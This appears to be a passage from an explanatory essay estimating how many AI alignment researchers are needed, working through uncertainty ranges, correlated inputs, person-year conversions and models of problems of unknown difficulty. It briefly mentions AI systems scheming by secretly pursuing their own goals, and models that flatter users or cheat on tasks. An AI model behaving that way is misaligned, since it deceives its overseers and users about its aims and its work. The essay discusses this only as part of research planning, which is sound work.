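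Dividing and multiplying 9,000 by 18 gives a 90% range of about 500 to 163,000 researchers. Multiplying the three errors together would give a factor of 100 and a range of 90 to 900,000. The estimate would be off by that much only if all three guesses were badly wrong in the same direction, and usually some of the errors cancel.

The low end of the range is roughly the size of today's field. If the field now has 770 technical researchers, the chance that they are enough is about 8%. The chance that even 90,000 would be too few is about 10%.

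The mean requirement is about 42,000 people, almost five times the median of 9,000, because a few cases need hundreds of thousands. There is about an 80% chance that the true requirement is below the mean. A planner who accepts even odds of having enough people can plan for 9,000, but one who wants 95% confidence needs 163,000.

The next table shows how much the range would shrink if somebody discovered the exact value of one input and it matched Kidd's guess.

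| Input known exactly | 90% range for researchers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 500 to 163,000 |
| Time left | 540 to 149,000 |
| Speed-up | 810 to 100,000 |
| Required work | 1,600 to 52,000 |

Knowing the date of AGI would barely narrow this estimate, though forecasters put a lot of effort into predicting it. The date matters much more for whether the field can reach a given size in time.

### Why single best guesses mislead

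*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines the same problem in the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. People usually enter a single number for each factor, which amounts to claiming complete certainty about all of them, even if they say that some are only guesses.

In the simplest example from Sandberg and colleagues, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. Each factor can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. With the middle value of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than one in 10^43. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both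 calculations, but in the second, a few very crowded galaxies keep the average up while many others are almost or completely empty.

Using realistic ranges for the actual equation, they found a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. For most factors they used a log-uniform distribution, in which every doubling within the range is equally likely.

They also tried a method that relies less on their own judgement. They collected published values for each factor, then repeatedly picked one value per factor at random and multiplied them. Most published totals were well above 100 civilisations, but the recombined values gave a 30% chance of fewer than one.

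We can do the same on a small scale for alignment. The work left could be 58,000 person-years (the corrected Manhattan figure), 90,000 (Dearnaley's) or 810,000 (Kidd's). The speed-up could be 1.9, 10 or 30 times, and the time left 1, 3 or 6.5 years. The 27 combinations give estimates from 300 to 426,000 researchers, with a median of about 7,300 and a mean of about 35,000. Three of the estimates are below 770.

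These results are close to the log-normal ones, but partly by luck, since different values would have given different results. The speed-ups of 1.9 and 10 also measure different things. Still, combining one writer's W with another's s clearly produces a wide range even without the bell curve.

### Inputs that move together

Both calculations treat the inputs as independent. Sandberg and colleagues do the same in their main results, although they note that strong enough correlations between factors can change conclusions of this kind. For alignment, at least two links between inputs are too important to leave out.

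The speed-up and the deadline are linked, because AI that helps alignment researchers will usually help capabilities researchers as well, and their progress brings AGI closer. If a planner raises the speed-up from 30 to 150 and leaves the deadline alone, Kidd's target falls from 9,000 to 1,800. If the faster research also halves the time left, the target is 3,600.

In the extreme case, the speed-up has no effect at all. Let C be the years of capabilities progress, at today's pace, that remain before the deadline, and let c be how much AI speeds up that progress. The time left is then C / c, and the headcount formula becomes:

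N = (W / C) × (c / s)

The answer now depends only on the ratio between how much AI speeds up alignment research and how much it speeds up capabilities research. If ten years of capabilities progress remain and AI speeds up both equally, an Apollo-sized problem needs 81,000 people, whether the speed-up is 2x or 200x. To bring the number back down to 9,000, AI would have to speed up alignment research nine times as much as capabilities research.

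Kidd's own inputs show how strong his assumption was. If capabilities research also went 30 times faster for three years, it would make as much progress as 90 years at today's pace. If AGI were only ten years away at today's pace, it would arrive four months into the speedup.

This formula is too pessimistic if AI companies have to wait for chips, power stations or long training runs, because faster research then brings the deadline forward by less than the speedup would suggest. But it shows why the plan to automate alignment research depends on how useful AI is for alignment research relative to capabilities research. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd described the aim as a system that speeds up alignment research "differentially over capabilities research".

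Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the difficulty of judging AI's work can also slow the automation of capabilities research, and that companies have good reason to solve it because it holds up valuable automation elsewhere. This offers some reassurance, but mistakes in judging work may be less dangerous in other fields. He also worries that AI may become useful across the sciences only after an explosion in AI progress has used up much of the time alignment researchers needed.

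The second link is between how hard alignment is and how much AI can help with it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that an automated research programme would have to estimate the chance that the next AI system is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. The estimate would need to be well calibrated as well as reassuring, and producing it involves several tasks whose results people find hard to check. If alignment needs an unusual amount of work, one likely reason is that it contains many such tasks, which are the ones AI is least able to speed up. W would then be high and s low, and both raise the number of researchers needed.

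The two links have opposite effects on the range. For each link, the table uses a moderate correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the two inputs.

| Assumption | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 500 to 163,000 | 42,000 |
| Faster AI research brings an earlier deadline | 610 to 133,000 | 34,000 |
| Harder alignment means less help from AI | 280 to 291,000 | 84,000 |
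| Both | 330 to 247,000 | 68,000 |

The link with the deadline narrows the range because a high speed-up now comes with less time to use it. This mostly removes the hopeful cases in which researchers get both powerful AI and plenty of time. The link with difficulty widens the range and doubles the mean, though nobody has measured either correlation.

### What counts as a person-year

The formula works only if a person-year means the same thing throughout. Kidd's calculation starts with years of work by Apollo engineers, then compares the result with a count of people at AI safety organisations.

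A year of an Apollo engineer's work generally went to a defined task in a programme where people already knew what they were building. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates how many people work at each organisation, so a year in its count can include management, fundraising, or research that turns out to have little to do with alignment. In one year, a researcher with AI help may do 30 years' worth of coding but only two years' worth of choosing which experiments to run.

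The list also misses some relevant work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* points out that people with capabilities job titles do much of the work on fixing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies pay for this work because customers don't want a model that flatters them or cheats on tasks.

Even modest conversions change the target a lot. Suppose an employee on the list spends 60% of the year on alignment research, and a typical new recruit is 60% as productive as an Apollo engineer. Replacing 9,000 Apollo engineers then takes 25,000 recruits. If modern tools, before counting any help from AI, make one year worth three from the 1960s, the number drops to about 8,300. This is close to the original 9,000 only because of the numbers chosen here, so the conversions can't be ignored.

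The speed-up has a similar problem, because it depends on which period it is measured against. METR compared Anthropic's pace with a period when researchers already had some help from AI. An estimate against no AI help would be higher. Dearnaley's 90,000 remaining person-years also partly reflect research done with AI help, since most of the progress he judged came from recent years. Dividing them by a speed-up measured against researchers without AI would count some of AI's help twice.

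The headcount is uncertain even before these conversions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of everything its author could find on hiring in the field that April, reports many gaps and says the only sources are often outdated or unreliable. None of the 90% ranges above allows for error in converting units. If the conversion could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the combined error with independent inputs would rise only from a factor of 18 to about 22, because W and s already contribute so much.

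### Unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work it takes to solve alignment, so nobody can say which headcount separates failure from success. A target of 9,000 suggests that a field of 8,000 fails and one of 9,000 succeeds. A sharp boundary could exist at some unknown headcount if alignment has a single solution that researchers have either found or not.

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a way to plan for such cases in the essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that a problem has a threshold, and that work below it achieves nothing. If people can't even guess the threshold to the nearest power of ten, he suggests treating it as log-uniform over the plausible range. The chance of success then rises smoothly with the amount of work, even though any actual attempt either succeeds or fails. If the range runs from x to y, the chance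 after z person-years is:

ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)

Dearnaley's estimates of 15,000 person-years for steam engine safety and 3.5 million for rocketry can serve as the ends of the range. The upper end is 233 times the lower, or nearly eight doublings, so each doubling of the work done within the range adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of success.

The table applies this to fields of different sizes. It adds three years of work to Dearnaley's central estimate of what the field has already done, which is 10,000 person-years.

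| Researchers | AI speed-up of 1.9 | AI speed-up of 10 | AI speed-up of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 | 0% | 15% | 31% |
| 1,400 | 3% | 23% | 40% |
| 4,500 | 16% | 42% | 61% |
| 9,000 | 26% | 54% | 73% |
| 18,000 | 37% | 66% | 86% |

With a thirtyfold speed-up, a field of 770 has less than a tenth of Kidd's target headcount but more than two fifths of the target's chance of success. Even a field that reaches the target of 9,000 people would fail about a quarter of the time. The 0% in the first row is an artefact of the range's sharp lower end. The researchers in that row would bring the total to about 14,400 person-years, just short of the range's minimum of 15,000, and a more realistic curve would give them a small chance of success.

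The range of 15,000 to 3.5 million person-years is arguably too narrow for a problem this poorly understood. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the method suits problems where no tfold interval has more than a 30% chance of containing the answer, but here each tenfold interval within the range has a 42% chance. To meet his condition with the same lower end, the upper end would have to be about 32 million, and each doubling would then add 9 percentage points. Raising the upper end ninefold therefore reduces the value of a doubling by less than a third, whereas raising W ninefold in the headcount formula multiplies the number of researchers by nine.

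He makes the same point about logarithms in a companion essay on the value of research, where he writes that a wrong guess about the range of difficulty rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten, as long as the problem is solvable and might be easy. Assuming that an impossible problem is possible is a much bigger mistake. If there is a 30% chance that no amount of ordinary research would solve alignment, every figure in the table must be multiplied by 0.7, so the 73% becomes 51%.

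The curve also has the wrong shape if part of the work is predictable, which may be true of the long final stage that Dearnaley expects. If that stage alone takes 50,000 person-years, the chance of finishing with less is zero, no matter how quickly someone has the main idea. The chance may then rise steeply just above 50,000, because the uncertain part of the work could turn out to be small.

Experience should also change the estimate. If the field reached 100,000 person-years without solving alignment and learned nothing else, about five doublings would remain, and each would add nearly 20 percentage points to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt adds the condition that people would have recognised success, which may not hold for alignment.

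### What one more researcher adds

People deciding whether to join the field sometimes divide its chance of success by the number of researchers. That gives the average contribution, but they need the marginal contribution, which is how much one more person raises the chance of success.

With a thirtyfold speed-up, the table gives a field of 9,000 researchers a 73% chance of success, an average of one in 12,000 per researcher. But one extra researcher, doing 90 person-years' worth of work in three years, raises the chance by only about one in 50,000, because the total amount of work is already so large. In a field of 770, the average is one in 2,500 and an extra researcher adds about one in 4,800. A new researcher therefore raises the chance of success about ten times as much in the smaller field, although success may be far from certain in both.

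Under this model, the average can also understate the value of an additional person-year. The first 15,000 person-years bring no chance of success by themselves, so an additional one is worth more than the average until the total reaches about 41,000. If AI gives little help, today's field is still below that total.

A wide range of possible difficulty also reduces how much any single recruitment drive can be expected to raise the chance of success. Someone certain that alignment takes 810,000 person-years would expect growth from 4,500 to 9,000 researchers to turn failure into success. In the table, the same growth raises the chance of success from 61% to 73%. Given the stakes, that increase could still justify spending a great deal of money, but the drive will probably not decide the outcome.

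Cotton-Barratt notes that for most research, extra work today speeds up a discovery that somebody would have made later anyway. He mentions breaking a cipher to read one message as an exception. Alignment is closer to the cipher, because a solution that arrives after an uncontrolled superintelligence is useless.

Cotton-Barratt has also argued that returns are roughly logarithmic across whole fields made up of many separate problems. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate scientific discoveries increase steadily while resources grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern. If alignment follows it, then within the range above, 21% annual growth in total work would raise the chance of success by about 3.5 percentage points a year, and 50% growth would raise it by 7.4.

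Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones, where four times as many contributors gives twice as many first-rate ones. He is unsure how well this count measures progress. If alignment is still a young field, the logarithmic model understates what growth would achieve. These diminishing returns are separate from the parallel exponent λ because they arise as researchers use up the easy problems.

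Logarithmic returns also favour preparing for an early deadline. If the field will have done 50,000 person-years of work by an early deadline and 500,000 by a late one, an extra person-year adds ten times as much in the early case. Work aimed at the early date is then as worthwhile as work aimed at the late one, even if the early date is only a tenth as likely.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, estimated the value of work on AI that arrives within 20 years relative to work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. He asked colleagues for three ratios: how likely early AI was compared with late AI, how useful today's work would be in each case, and how much less total work the early case would receive. Multiplying the median answers of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 made work on early AI about three times as valuable, but multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12 and multiplying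 the highest gives 153. A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, made work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude and that early AI might deserve more attention than it was getting.

### The case for rough estimates

The calculation exposes assumptions to criticism, which is one reason to do it even though three inputs can produce anything from 500 to 163,000 researchers. Kidd had written down both a thirtyfold speed-up and a three-year wait, so Shlegeris could object that they were inconsistent. If Kidd had said only that the field should be much larger, his view might have rested on the same inconsistency without anyone noticing.

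*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimated the impact of one more early-career researcher and ran into a similar problem in 2026. Its author found that one figure, 0.75%, had no source they could identify, and thought other inputs were probably wrong too. They now defend the article only as showing that even assumptions sceptical of AI imply a high minimum value for such a career. This narrower claim is reasonable if every input really is pessimistic, but a minimum that depends on an unsourced figure is no more reliable than that figure.

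In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky made a related defence of a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with biology to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but still found the method useful because he wanted it only to set limits on the date.

*Biological Anchors* forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the forecast's assumptions mostly held up better than those of its challengers, but that AGI dates centred on the 2050s no longer seem plausible. So a chain of estimates can be largely right in its parts and still give a result that is wrong by decades. The forecast was a good reason to reject the idea that AI was centuries away, but anyone who relied on the 10% for 2031 would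 probably have prepared too slowly.

A headcount estimate can rule out complacency in the same way. If the field needs somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 people, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, but today's 770 is too few anywhere in that range. The range calculated from Kidd's inputs includes today's headcount, so it doesn't show for certain that the field is too small. But complacency requires confidence that the present headcount is enough, and the chance of it being enough is only 8% by this calculation.

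The smaller, corrected Manhattan Project total of 58,000 person-years gives a target of 640 researchers, which is below today's 770. Assuming the same errors, there is still a 46% chance that 770 are too few, and 95% confidence of having enough would take about 11,600. To justify not growing the field, a planner would need a much lower estimate of the work or good evidence that the errors are much smaller than they appear.

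In 1942, Groves wanted a precise figure for how much material a bomb needed, but the amount remained uncertain until shortly before the first test in July 1945. He went ahead without it because any amount in the scientists' range would need production plants that nobody had built.
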